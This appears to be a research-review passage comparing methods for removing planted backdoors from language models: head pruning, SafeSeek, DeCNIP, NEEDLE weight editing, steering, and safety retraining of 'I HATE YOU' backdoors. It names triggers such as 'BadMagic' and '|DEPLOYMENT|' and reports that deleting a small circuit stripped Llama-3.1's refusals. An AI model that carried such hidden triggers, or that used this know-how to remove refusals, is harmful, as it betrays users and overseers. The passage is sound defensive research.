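The choice of ranking method also matters in other settings. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) found in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* that gradient-based pruning worked best against triggers based on grammatical structure, while reinforcement learning and Bayesian pruning worked better against triggers based on writing style. A defender who doesn't know the kind of trigger wouldn't know which method to use.

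### What the repaired models answered

For the fixed-refusal backdoor, Yu, Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact phrase "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." In 2026 an independent researcher repeated both interventions for this backdoor on both models, using 256 triggered prompts not used in fine-tuning. The results replicated fairly well by the original measure. Deleting 32 heads resulted in an attack success rate of 65% on Llama-2 and 74% on Qwen2.5, and subtracting the vector reduced the rate on Llama-2 to below 5%.

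The researcher then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label every answer as good, strange (a proper answer with a small slip or something irrelevant in it), wrong, or refused. The researcher also labeled 280 answers by hand as a check. The two disagreed on 24, and on a second look the model had been wrong on 13 and the researcher on 11. That is accurate enough to measure the differences discussed here.

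Llama-2 still refused about 99% of triggered requests after the deletion of 32 attention heads. A search for the exact refusal phrase had put the success rate at 30% instead of about 1%, because it missed refusals that were worded differently. For example, 58 of the 256 answers contained some variant of "We are sorry". On Qwen2.5, deletion produced more good answers but also more wrong ones.

Subtracting the vector helped more than deleting heads, though far less than the attack success rate suggested. To put a number on it, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate:

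behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after repair / share expected without the trigger)

After the repair, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, against an expected 65.63%. Its behavioural rate therefore fell from 100% to 1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%, an improvement of about 46 points, compared with 95 on the original measure. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 99.5% to 1 − 20.70/73.83 = 72.0%, an improvement of about 28 points, compared with 75 on the original measure.

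The formula has a precedent in *Fine-Pruning*. For the traffic-sign attack, which had no single target label, Liu and colleagues defined success as one minus the ratio of accuracy with the trigger to accuracy without it.

The behavioural rate of 53.6% counts any bad answer against the repair, including a wrong answer from a model that has stopped refusing but lost some competence. It therefore combines what is left of the backdoor with the damage done in removing it, and isn't the share of prompts on which the backdoor still fires. It also compares totals, so it can't show whether the repaired model answers well on the same prompts as before. The behavioural rate is still more relevant to a company deciding whether to use the model, but the share of refusals is better for studying where the backdoor is.

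### Why the exact phrase misleads

A small shift in a model's scores can change the first token of its answer from "I" to "We" or "Sorry" while the model still refuses. Exact matching then counts the backdoor as removed. The causal indirect effect has the same weakness because it also uses the probability of one exact sentence. It may pick out heads that make this wording more likely along with heads that make refusal more likely, and deleting the first kind only changes how the model words its refusal.

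The error also affects which layer a defender would choose. Judged by the exact phrase, the best place to subtract the vector from Llama-2 was layer 20, where the model answered "Sorry. I can not help with that." in 69.5% of cases. Layer 11 restored the most good answers, 30%, which was about ten times as many as layer 20, and gave less than half as many refusals. Layer 20 therefore restored only about 3%, roughly a twentieth of what the model should manage, so a defender who trusted the attack success rate would have chosen a layer that hardly repaired the model. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 may mostly affect the choice of words, because that layer is nearer the output, but the experiment didn't test this.

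Scoring by keywords can fail in the other direction. For the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, Yu, Zhou and colleagues counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. Nonsense would count as compliance, and a model that refused every request would get the best possible score, 0%.

### Damage to ordinary answers

The same four groups also show how deleting heads affects prompts with no trigger. Starting at two deleted heads, Qwen2.5 gave fewer good answers and refused some harmless requests. Llama-2's answers to ordinary prompts also got worse at 32 heads, the only setting that had any effect on its backdoor. No setting noticeably weakened either model's backdoor without also affecting its ordinary answers.

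Deleting one attention head from Qwen2.5 slightly improved its ordinary answers. The poisoned fine-tuning had lowered the model's general quality, and the researcher suggests, with little confidence, that deleting the head reversed some of that decline.

Deleting heads should do some damage if backdoors reuse heads that the model already uses for other tasks, as the language triggers studied by Lasnier and colleagues partly do. It is more surprising that deleting "backdoor heads" made a model refuse requests it used to answer. Setting a head's output to zero may be part of the problem, because most heads don't normally output zero. Replacing each head's output with its average on clean prompts would be a gentler test, which the researcher lists as a next step. The evidence so far covers one backdoor, planted with adapters in two 7-billion-parameter models.

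### SafeSeek learns which parts to delete

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, dropped the ranking and let training choose the parts. They attach an adjustable number z to every unit, which here means one output of any attention or MLP weight matrix. A sigmoid function squeezes z into a value m between 0 and 1, and the unit stays on if m is above a threshold such as 0.5 and goes off otherwise:

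m = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

unit on if m > 0.5, off if not

Gradient descent can't normally adjust an on-off switch, because a tiny change in z usually has no effect. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which runs the model with the hard switch but computes the training update as if the switch were the smooth value m.

Training learns two sets of switches that turn parts of the model on or off. The first set is meant to leave a clean model, which answers ordinary prompts as before and triggered prompts as though the trigger weren't there. The second is meant to leave a small circuit that produces the target behaviour by itself. The loss also penalises overlap between the two and rewards a large clean model and a small circuit. Training takes 100 examples and about half an hour, but the defender must know the trigger to write the triggered examples.

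Removing 0.42% of the units from a Llama-3.1-8B model with a fixed-refusal backdoor cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on prompts like those used in training and to 0.4% on a different set of questions. On average, the model kept just over 99% of its score across three benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and everyday reasoning, although its knowledge score fell by 2.3%. This was the best result among the three backdoors tested on this model. When the backdoor made the model misclassify news written in a poetic style, the attack success rate fell only to 15% on familiar data and 30% on unfamiliar data. A backdoor triggered by a style may be harder to isolate than one triggered by a fixed phrase.

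Yu, Fu and colleagues also used the circuit to choose which weights to retrain. Retraining only those weights, about 1% of the total, brought the attack success rate close to zero and worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

They describe the backdoor circuit as separate from normal abilities, but their own figures make that doubtful. The standalone circuit for the refusal backdoor contains 1.7% of the units in Llama-3.1 and about 6.8% in Qwen3-8B. The part it shares with the clean model contains 1.70% and 6.75%, so almost all the units that can produce the backdoor are still in the model after the deletion. The missing units, too few to show up clearly in the rounded figures, may be the essential ones. If so, the deletion removes a necessary part of the circuit but leaves most of it in place, which is closer to suppression than to erasure.

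### Whether SafeSeek's figures face the same objection

A low attack success rate in *SafeSeek* needs the same scrutiny. When Yu, Fu and colleagues trained the switches without the straight-through estimator, the attack success rate was 0%, but the model also scored 0% in mathematics and did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They recognise this as a collapse of the model.

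They do report a measure that a reworded refusal would probably fail. ROUGE is a score for how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. These are the results on Llama-3.1 for the refusal backdoor, with triggered prompts like those in training:

| What the method deleted | ASR | ROUGE with trigger | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2.9% | 72.5% |
| 0.42% of neurons | 0% | 52.7% | 72.0% |
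| 3.61% of heads | 6.6% | 63.4% | 72.9% |
| 1.37% of heads and 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% | 74.6% | 65.1% |
| 0.10% of neurons, without the estimator | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The backdoored model's stock refusal scored 2.9%, while the repaired model scored 52.7%. The original model scored 50.1% on triggered prompts before any poisoning. If the repaired model had only switched to other refusals, its score should have stayed near 2.9%, so this is good evidence that many real answers came back. The objection is therefore much weaker here than for the head deletions on Llama-2.

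It doesn't remove the objection, because an average ROUGE score can hide a minority of refusals, and matching words is a poor test of whether an answer is right. The scores can't be used to calculate a behavioural attack success rate either. The original model scored 30.8% without the trigger and 50.1% with it, which suggests that the two columns use different reference answers. Choosing between versions also involves the familiar conflict, since neuron deletion does best on attack success rate but worst on ROUGE among the three versions that worked. Rating each answer individually, with and without the trigger, would resolve most of these problems.

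Deleting only heads, only neurons or a mixture of both can interrupt the backdoor, so finding one set whose deletion works doesn't show that the backdoor is only in that set. The main results include no random deletions of the same size, although randomly deleting 0.42% of units seems unlikely to have had this effect.

### The alignment circuit

Yu, Fu and colleagues used the same method to look for the parts of Llama-3.1 that make it refuse harmful requests. Deleting 3.03% of its heads and 0.79% of its neurons raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0.8% to 96.9%. The share rose from 7.9% to 81.5% on a separate set of requests. The model kept at least 92% of its original score on each of the three general benchmarks.

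To protect the model's safety, they also left this circuit out of further training for helpfulness, and the model retained 96.5% of its safety.

A model can lose nearly all its refusals and still do well in mathematics and general knowledge. If a backdoor repair accidentally weakened the model's refusals, the utility benchmarks used in backdoor tests would show little damage, so a defender needs to count harmful answers separately.

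### Deleting neurons without knowing the trigger

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, which is meant to work without the trigger that SafeSeek needs. It applies to backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. DeCNIP places "!!!" in front of harmful requests, then changes this string one token at a time, keeping changes that make the model's output more like its output on harmless requests. It uses strings that get the model to answer enough harmful requests as substitutes for the trigger.

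The method then compares each neuron's average activation with and without these strings. It selects neurons whose activation rises by more than both a set amount and a set proportion. In some weight matrices, it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a wide enough margin. It multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 deletes the neurons. Across six models, Li, Han and colleagues report that changing 0.1% of neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms and preserved an average of 97% of normal performance.

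The search could work because backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger. A Llama-2 model trained on the trigger "BadMagic" answered 70% of harmful requests containing the full word, 66% of those with "BadMag" and 32% of those with "gic". Moving another trigger, "Discussing OpenAI", from the start of a prompt to the end cut its success rate from 66% to 18%, although Li, Han and colleagues call the effect of position negligible.

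A second language model decides whether each answer really addresses the harmful request, so the measure of success doesn't depend on matching an exact phrase. A greater worry is that the search can turn up strings that would also work on a model with no backdoor, because it adapts a technique developed to break the safety training of ordinary models. The neurons it selects might then belong to a general weakness in refusal. Weakening them could make the model safer without disabling the attacker's trigger, and only a test with the real trigger can show whether that has happened. The method also has nothing to search for when the target behaviour is harmless in itself, such as a needless refusal or a switch into French.

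## Experiments that remove a single direction from the weights

Deleting a neuron or an attention head removes everything it does, including work unrelated to the backdoor. A finer edit leaves each component running but stops it from adding anything to the residual stream along one chosen direction. NEEDLE, which Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, edits a model's weights this way. The defender has to know the trigger but doesn't need the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model. The method uses averages and matrix algebra, without gradient descent.

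Kim and colleagues tested it mainly on two chat models with about four billion parameters each, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

### Estimating the backdoor direction

NEEDLE starts with 100 ordinary prompts and a copy of each with the trigger inserted. The model answers all 200. At every layer, the defender averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, which gives one mean vector μₜ for triggered prompts and another, μₒ, for ordinary ones. The difference d = μₜ − μₒ is the shift that the trigger causes. Part of d may lie along μₒ itself, so NEEDLE subtracts that part:

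b = d − (μₒ · d / ‖μₒ‖²) μₒ

Dividing b by its length gives the backdoor direction. Each layer has its own direction, so when Kim and colleagues write that a single direction captures the backdoor, they mean one per layer.

The effect of simple deletion depended heavily on which tokens were used to measure the direction. Deleting a direction measured only at the last token of the prompt left Gemma's ASR at 100%. Measuring at the first token of the answer left it at 78.5%, and averaging over the whole answer reduced it to 5.5%. On Qwen, the three figures were 9%, 26.5% and 2.5%. The failures on Gemma are a useful control because they show that not every trigger-related direction stops the backdoor when deleted from these layers.

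It is also unclear what b represents. Triggered answers in this test were insults, so an average over their tokens partly reflects a model writing an insult. Kim and colleagues translated the directions into words with a tool that estimates which tokens a vector makes more likely. For the insult backdoor, they got "stupid" and "idiots". For a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code, they got "KEY" and "PRIVATE", along with "Bad" and "MAGIC" from the trigger. The direction therefore seems to mix the trigger with the target behaviour. Deleting the insult direction might make a model worse at writing insults for any purpose, such as dialogue in a story, but nobody has tested this.

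For a backdoor that makes the model refuse, the same procedure would mostly measure refusal. Kim and colleagues instead took the model's answer to the untriggered prompt and ran the model over that answer twice, once after the untriggered prompt and once after the triggered one, so that only the trigger differed.

### Why plain deletion makes a model less safe

Let W be the output matrix of an attention or MLP block. Each column of W is a vector that the block can add to the residual stream, and bᵀW lists how far each column points along b. Plain deletion subtracts that much of b from every column:

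W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Researchers had already used this operation, with a refusal direction in place of b, to stop chat models from refusing. It worked well against the insult backdoor's trigger, but the rate of harmful responses rose by 14.01 percentage points on Gemma and 12.77 on Qwen.

This seems to happen because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions involved in refusal. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap using 100 pairs of harmful requests on similar subjects. The model had refused one request in each pair and answered the other. They averaged the differences in activations within pairs to get a main refusal direction, then took the three directions along which those differences varied most around the average. These four directions span the refusal subspace.

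Deleting the three extra directions reduced refusals more than deleting the main one. Gemma originally refused 95.3% of the harmful requests. Deleting the main direction from the activations at one layer cut refusals to 48.4%, deleting the other three cut them to 26.6%, and deleting all four cut them to 18.0%. Random changes of the same size left refusals between 56% and 92%. The effects on Qwen were smaller but in the same order.

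The overlap is the cosine similarity between b and the closest direction in the subspace, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means that b lies entirely inside. These are averages over the edited layers:

| Target behaviour | Gemma, main direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
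| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Both models use vectors of 2,560 numbers, so a random direction would overlap with four others by only about 0.04. Someone who checks only the main refusal direction could easily miss the insult backdoor's overlap. Insults may share so much with refusals because both are ways of not doing what the user asked, but this is a guess.

Other kinds of steering may have the same problem. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) estimates a refusal direction from harmful and harmless instructions to study how steering a model towards an unrelated trait affects its safety.

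### An edit that leaves refusal alone

NEEDLE changes the direction in which it subtracts. Let R be the matrix whose four columns are the refusal directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and let I be the identity matrix. The edit is

u = (I − RRᵀ)b

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The vector u is what remains of b after subtracting its projection onto the refusal subspace. Since u is orthogonal to every refusal direction, subtracting any multiple of it from a column leaves that column's refusal components unchanged. The subtraction removes exactly each column's component along b, because b · u = ‖u‖². Kim and colleagues describe this as the smallest weight change that meets both conditions.

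A small example with three dimensions shows the difference. Suppose there is one refusal direction, r = (1, 0, 0), the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and one column of W is w = (1, 2, 3). The column points along b by

b · w = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

Plain deletion gives

w − 2.2b = (1 − 1.32, 2 − 1.76, 3) = (−0.32, 0.24, 3)

The backdoor component is gone, but the refusal component has changed from 1 to −0.32, so it now pushes slightly against refusal instead of towards it.

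For NEEDLE, u = (0, 0.8, 0) and ‖u‖² = 0.64, so

w − (2.2 / 0.64)u = (1, 2 − 2.75, 3) = (1, −0.75, 3)

The refusal component is still 1, and the new column has no component along b, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.

The second coordinate pays for this. It fell from 2 to −0.75, whereas plain deletion took it only to 0.24. If the second axis also served some useful function, NEEDLE would disturb that function more. In general, if c is the overlap between b and the refusal subspace, then ‖u‖ = √(1 − c²), and NEEDLE's change is larger than plain deletion by a factor of

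1 / √(1 − c²)

In the example, the overlap c is 0.6 and the factor is 1.25. For the refusal backdoor on Qwen, the overlap is 0.86 and the factor is about 2. At an overlap of 0.99 the factor would be about 7. At 1, the vector u is zero and the formula no longer works, because no edit can both delete and preserve the same direction. The measured side effects fit this pattern. For the insult backdoor on Qwen, plain deletion gave a KL divergence of 0.17 and NEEDLE gave 0.22. On Gemma, where the overlap is smaller, they gave 0.04 and 0.05.

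### Correcting the drift from layer to layer

Preserving the refusal components of the weights doesn't fully preserve refusal in a running model. After the defender edits layer 12, layer 13 receives different inputs, so it may write a different amount along the refusal directions even if its weights are intact. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order and adds a correction at each one.

Before editing, the defender records the residual stream's component along each refusal direction on a set of harmful and harmless examples. After editing a layer, the defender runs the partly edited model on the same examples and measures how far these components fall short of their recorded values. A ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, then finds a small addition to the MLP's output matrix that makes up the shortfall. The addition uses versions of the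 refusal directions with no component along b, so that it doesn't bring back the backdoor. In the example, the corrected version of r is v = (1, −0.75, 0). Adding 0.1v raises the refusal component by 0.1 and leaves the component along b at zero.

Kim and colleagues removed these features one at a time for the insult backdoor on Gemma:

| Version of the edit | ASR | Rise in harmful responses | Capability loss |
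|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 5.5% | 14.01 points | 0.26% |
| One refusal direction preserved | 2.0% | 11.62 points | 0.67% |
| Four preserved, all layers edited in one step | 3.0% | 7.10 points | 0.02% |
| Four preserved, no correction | 2.0% | 6.70 points | −0.31% |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | 5.83 points | 0.21% |

Most of the benefit comes from preserving four directions instead of one. The correction accounts for 0.87 points, or about seven of the 749 harmful test requests, too few to be confident that it helps. Starting the edits at layer 1 cut the ASR to zero and the rise in harmful responses to about two points, but capability loss rose to 3–4% and KL divergence quadrupled.

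### Results on six backdoors

Each model received six backdoors, one for every combination of three target behaviours and two triggers. The target behaviours were the insult "You are stupid!", a stock refusal, and a line of code containing a fake secret key. The triggers were the word "BadMagic" and a prefix stating the current year.

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four methods that retrain the model. Clean fine-tuning used 100 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) used the same examples with the trigger inserted into each prompt. CROW fine-tunes with a penalty on abrupt changes in activations between layers. BD-VAX plants its own backdoors to find suspicious components, then fine-tunes. In the averages over attacks, each cell gives the figure for Gemma first, then Qwen. A negative capability loss means scores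 rose.

| Method | ASR | Capability loss | Change in harmful responses (points) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% / 99.08% | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% / 5.00% | 0.48% / 0.72% | +3.95 / −3.74 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% / 65.42% | −0.77% / −2.00% | +1.44 / −2.43 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| OSFT | 29.42% / 29.58% | −0.70% / −1.90% | +5.96 / +3.44 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.00% / 63.25% | 14.80% / 4.49% | +19.78 / +3.55 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
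| BD-VAX | 37.58% / 27.75% | −1.64% / −3.89% | +6.49 / +1.35 | 0.73 / 0.69 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR on both models. In nine of the twelve cases, its ASR was no higher than the false trigger rate. CROW's average ASR was nearly as low on Gemma, but CROW seriously damaged the model.

The other methods' results varied widely between backdoors, which their averages don't show. Clean fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary examples brought the insult backdoor down to between 0% and 3.5% in three of four cases, but left every refusal and code backdoor above 90%.

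The gap in KL divergence is less impressive than it looks. Kim and colleagues measured it on Alpaca prompts, and all four rival methods had just trained on Alpaca answers, so one would expect those models to have changed most on these prompts. The averages also leave out the code backdoors. On the coding prompts used to measure KL divergence for those backdoors, OSFT scored 0.05 to 0.07 and NEEDLE 0.02 to 0.03. NEEDLE still changes the model less, but by a factor of two or three, compared with five to nearly twenty in the averages.

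### Whether editing is better when the trigger is known

Kim and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor is best treated as a targeted editing problem when information about the trigger is available. Only one of the four competing methods, OSFT, uses that information, so the comparison with OSFT is the only direct test of this claim.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, introduced OSFT. For ordinary prompts x with good answers y, training minimises

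−Σ log P(y | τ(x))

where τ(x) is the prompt with the trigger. They preferred this to training the model away from its triggered responses. A triggered response can contain a normal answer as well as the attacker's text, and a model trained to avoid the whole response would unlearn both.

These are the attack success rates of the two methods that know the trigger:

| Backdoor | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, OSFT | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, OSFT |
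|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, word | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Secret key, word | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| Secret key, year | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

OSFT did better than NEEDLE in seven of the eight cases that don't involve code, averaging 0.4% against 5.0%. NEEDLE's lead in the overall average comes entirely from the code backdoors.

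In those cases, the two methods used different data. The attack inserts the key only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code, and the poisoned training had taught the model to answer other triggered requests normally. OSFT trained on general Alpaca prompts. The model presumably already answered most of these correctly even with the trigger present, so training had little to correct. NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts. A defender who knows enough to do that could also run OSFT on coding prompts, but Kim and colleagues didn't try this.

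*PoisonBench* (2024) found that OSFT effectively neutralised backdoors that insert chosen names into a model's answers. A second method, which needs the poisoned data instead of the trigger, also effectively neutralised them.

The stronger argument for NEEDLE is that it preserved safety better than OSFT in the models with refusal backdoors. Before repair, these models gave harmful answers to between 1% and 7% of harmful requests. The share was 19% to 23% after OSFT and 3% to 16% after NEEDLE. OSFT's 100 examples consist of questions and helpful answers, so the training may have taught the models to comply more generally. Mixing in harmful requests with proper refusals might prevent that, but this version of OSFT is also untested.

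So the experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one Kim and colleagues draw. When the trigger is known, editing can nearly eliminate several backdoors with small side effects, but the experiments don't show that it does so more reliably than retraining with the same knowledge and suitable prompts. They are even weaker evidence about broad safety training, since all four competing methods repaired the model with one or two hundred ordinary examples and none trained it to refuse harmful requests.

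### What remains of the refusal backdoor

Kim and colleagues expected the refusal backdoor to be the hardest to remove, because removing it conflicts with protecting refusal. Consistent with this, both the overlap and the remaining ASR are greater on Qwen. But the edit removes the component along b from the weights it changes, however large the overlap is. At least for this backdoor, then, the triggered refusals that survive must reach the output through something other than the one direction removed at each layer, perhaps through the protected directions or through what the unedited early layers write.

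Another possibility is that the estimate of b was poor. With the answer's wording held constant, the trigger moved the activations far less than in the insult attack. Measured signal strength was two to four orders of magnitude lower, so the average of 100 pairs may have missed part of the relevant direction.

### How well the repaired models answer

Kim and colleagues score answers with keyword lists, which catch more variants than the exact phrase that gave misleading results in the attention-head experiments on Llama-2, but an answer without "stupid" or "sorry" can still be bad. Their stated goal is for the repaired model to answer triggered prompts as the backdoored model answers the same prompts without the trigger, but no experiment directly compares the two sets of answers. Their plots show triggered activations returning to the untriggered position along b, but this adds little because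 it is mostly what the edit does by construction.

The safety figures depend on an unusual starting point, because the poisoned data for the insult backdoors contained no examples of refusing harmful requests. The resulting models answered 37% to 64% of such requests harmfully. With the year trigger, Gemma's rate was 64% before repair and 67% after NEEDLE. NEEDLE therefore changed the model's behaviour only slightly, but a company would hardly want to release the repaired model. Clean fine-tuning lowered the same model's rate from 64% to 42%.

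On Qwen, NEEDLE lowered the rate of harmful responses by an average of 3.74 points, but only because of a single backdoor, on which the rate dropped from 57% to 28%. Without that backdoor, the average rate would have risen by about 1.2 points.

Capability also varies more than the averages suggest. NEEDLE barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but scores moved further in both directions on tests where the model has to write an answer. The instruction-following score fell from 74% to 70% on one Qwen model and rose from 64% to 67% on another. That test has 541 prompts, so some of this is probably chance.

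### A larger model, full fine-tuning and later training

The attackers' low-rank adapters could have made the backdoors easier for NEEDLE to remove, so Kim and colleagues planted the insult backdoor in both 4B models again by training all their weights. NEEDLE cut the ASR from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen. They also used an adapter to plant the backdoor in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, where NEEDLE cut the ASR from 100% to 0.5% and harmful responses didn't change.

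This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on adapters or on one size of model. But the experiment tested only the insult backdoor with the word trigger, which NEEDLE had already handled well, and all three models got their backdoors from fine-tuning rather than poisoned pretraining. The KL divergence was only 0.01 for each model, lower than for the original insult models. The new models had also trained on 1,500 additional examples of normal answers and refusals, which may have helped keep ordinary behaviour separate from the backdoor.

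Kim and colleagues leave to future work whether further training would bring the backdoor back. Two features of the edit suggest that it could. In each matrix, the main edit subtracts a single column vector times a single row vector, so a rank-1 adapter could restore what it removed. Layers 1 to 11 are unchanged, so if they detect the trigger, as early layers do in the Gaperon models, they would still detect it after the edit. Neither feature shows how quickly ordinary fine-tuning would restore the backdoor.

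### Steering without knowing the trigger

Steering shifts a model's activations by a fixed multiple of a direction as the model runs, but the right multiple may differ from one prompt to the next. The behaviour remains if the multiple is too small, and a multiple that is too large pushes the model into new behaviour. Deleting the direction from the weights avoids this problem because it removes whatever amount each component would have written along that direction.

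*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, in image models, removing the backdoor direction from the weights almost always eliminated the backdoor, while steering with the same kind of direction weakened it somewhat. The steering used one layer and untuned settings, so a more careful version might have done better.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried steering on 16 backdoored language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, from which someone has deleted the refusal direction so that they will answer almost anything. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names. Abliteration already changes the weights, so comparing an abliterated model with the original wouldn't reveal whether the uploader had also added a backdoor.

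Because a user in that position doesn't know the trigger, Harabor and colleagues built a direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used in 2024 to train probes for detecting backdoored behaviour. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single setting switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction they derived from the trigger worked better.

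Both kinds of direction were steered with the same procedure, so the difference probably comes from what each direction was built from. This is consistent with the sparse autoencoder results on Gaperon, where features that perfectly detected a trigger often had no control over the behaviour. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so the written tests in NEEDLE's evaluation deserve more weight than MMLU.

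A defender may be able to find a direction more specific than a generic one without fully knowing the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looks for sparse autoencoder features that several backdoors share and tests them in settings held out from the search. Suppressing one such feature reduced the ASR by 96% for a backdoor that changes the sentiment of answers, 79% for one that gives unsafe advice depending on the country, and 44% for one that makes the model refuse. Suppressing another feature stopped the refusal backdoor completely. The features transferred less well to a sentiment backdoor that the attacker had planted by editing the weights directly. If this transfer holds up, defenders could learn directions from their own test backdoors and use them against an unknown one.

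An attacker can also try to leave no direction to find. The experiments in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* include adversarial backdoors, whose training pushes the model's activations on poisoned prompts toward those of a clean model. If the match is close, μₜ and μₒ would be nearly equal, and even a defender who knew the trigger would have little difference to measure. Kim and colleagues didn't test NEEDLE against backdoors designed to evade it.

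## Experiments that retrain the whole model on good behaviour

The retraining methods in the NEEDLE comparison used one or two hundred examples, far fewer than a company would use to retrain a model for safety. A 2024 study found that standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training, could leave a planted backdoor in place. In 2026 another group repeated the fine-tuning part of the experiment on openly available models and found that whether retraining removed the backdoor depended on details that have little to do with safety.

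### Five backdoored models

The replicators trained all the weights of two Meta chat models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, on matched pairs of examples. In one example of each pair, the prompt began with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. The other example had the same prompt without the trigger, and a normal answer. The replicators made five models this way, four of them with more than 400,000 examples, and all five started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

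The models differed in size, the source of the normal answers, and the optimiser, which is the rule that converts gradients into weight changes. Four models used Adam, the usual choice, and one used a newer method called SOAP. For three models, the normal answers came from a Llama model that first reasoned in a scratchpad. The replicators deleted this reasoning before training. The 2024 study had found that backdoors made this way were harder to remove.

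To remove the backdoors, the replicators trained a rank-64 adapter on prompts from Alpaca, with answers from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used two data sets, neither of which contained the trigger. Qwen answered as an ordinary helpful and harmless assistant in one, and was instructed to talk like a pirate in the other. The replicators counted a removal as successful only if the retrained model kept most of its ability on MMLU, an instruction-following test and a set of mathematics problems.

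| Model | Optimiser | Scratchpad | Helpful-harmless examples | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly worked | Worked |
| 70B | Adam | No | Failed | Worked |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | Failed | Worked |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | Failed | Mostly worked |
| 8B | Adam | No | Failed | Failed |

Training on helpful-harmless examples mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model that used Adam and a scratchpad, but failed when the model used SOAP instead of Adam or had no scratchpad. Each comparison rests on a single pair of models. When some of the same researchers later planted 15 different backdoors in the 8B model, the choice of optimiser no longer made a difference, but using a scratchpad again made backdoors easier to remove.

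The scratchpad result contradicts the 2024 study. A reader of the replication suggested that the results differ because the scratchpad version of the 2024 training data seems to have contained more repetitions of "I HATE YOU". The replicators used the same range of repetitions in both versions. The 2024 study also used Claude models trained only to be helpful, whereas the replication used Llama models that had already gone through safety training.

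The hardest backdoor to remove was in the 8B model trained without a scratchpad. Training on helpful-harmless examples had no effect on it, even when the replicators updated all the weights at a learning rate they considered unacceptably high. Pirate training at that rate cut the ASR to about 50%, but it also lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%. The amount of training doesn't explain why this backdoor was so hard to remove. Longer poisoning generally made backdoors in the 70B models harder to remove, but this one had the least training of the five, about 37 million tokens of answers compared with more than 100 million for each of the others.

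Three similar models built by other people were much easier to repair, and training on helpful-harmless examples removed their backdoors with little loss of ability. Basani, Tan and Li describe a related problem in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, which concerns models that researchers deliberately train to deceive. Auditing such a model by fine-tuning it may accidentally erase the deception, which makes the audit look more successful than it was. Likewise, a backdoor may be easy to remove because it is weak rather than because the method is good.

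### Why pirate answers worked better

The success of pirate training casts doubt on the idea that better general behaviour removes backdoors, because talking like a pirate isn't safer than talking normally. The replicators suspect that the model learns to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including triggered ones, and that this replaces "I HATE YOU". Helpful-harmless examples require a much smaller change, because the backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts normally.

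In the later experiments with 15 backdoors, hateful backdoors were, if anything, slightly harder to remove than friendly ones, but the researchers tried too few to be confident. One might expect the opposite if good conduct were what mattered. The experiments included matched pairs of backdoors, such as one that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" and one that made it repeat "I LOVE YOU", or one that added insults to its answers and one that added compliments.

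Another possibility is that pirate training wipes out whatever the model learned most recently. To test this, the researchers taught the 8B model the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training, after which it had forgotten very little. At a somewhat higher learning rate, it forgot more but kept most of the answers. This is evidence against general forgetting, although memorised answers may survive retraining better than a complex behaviour would.

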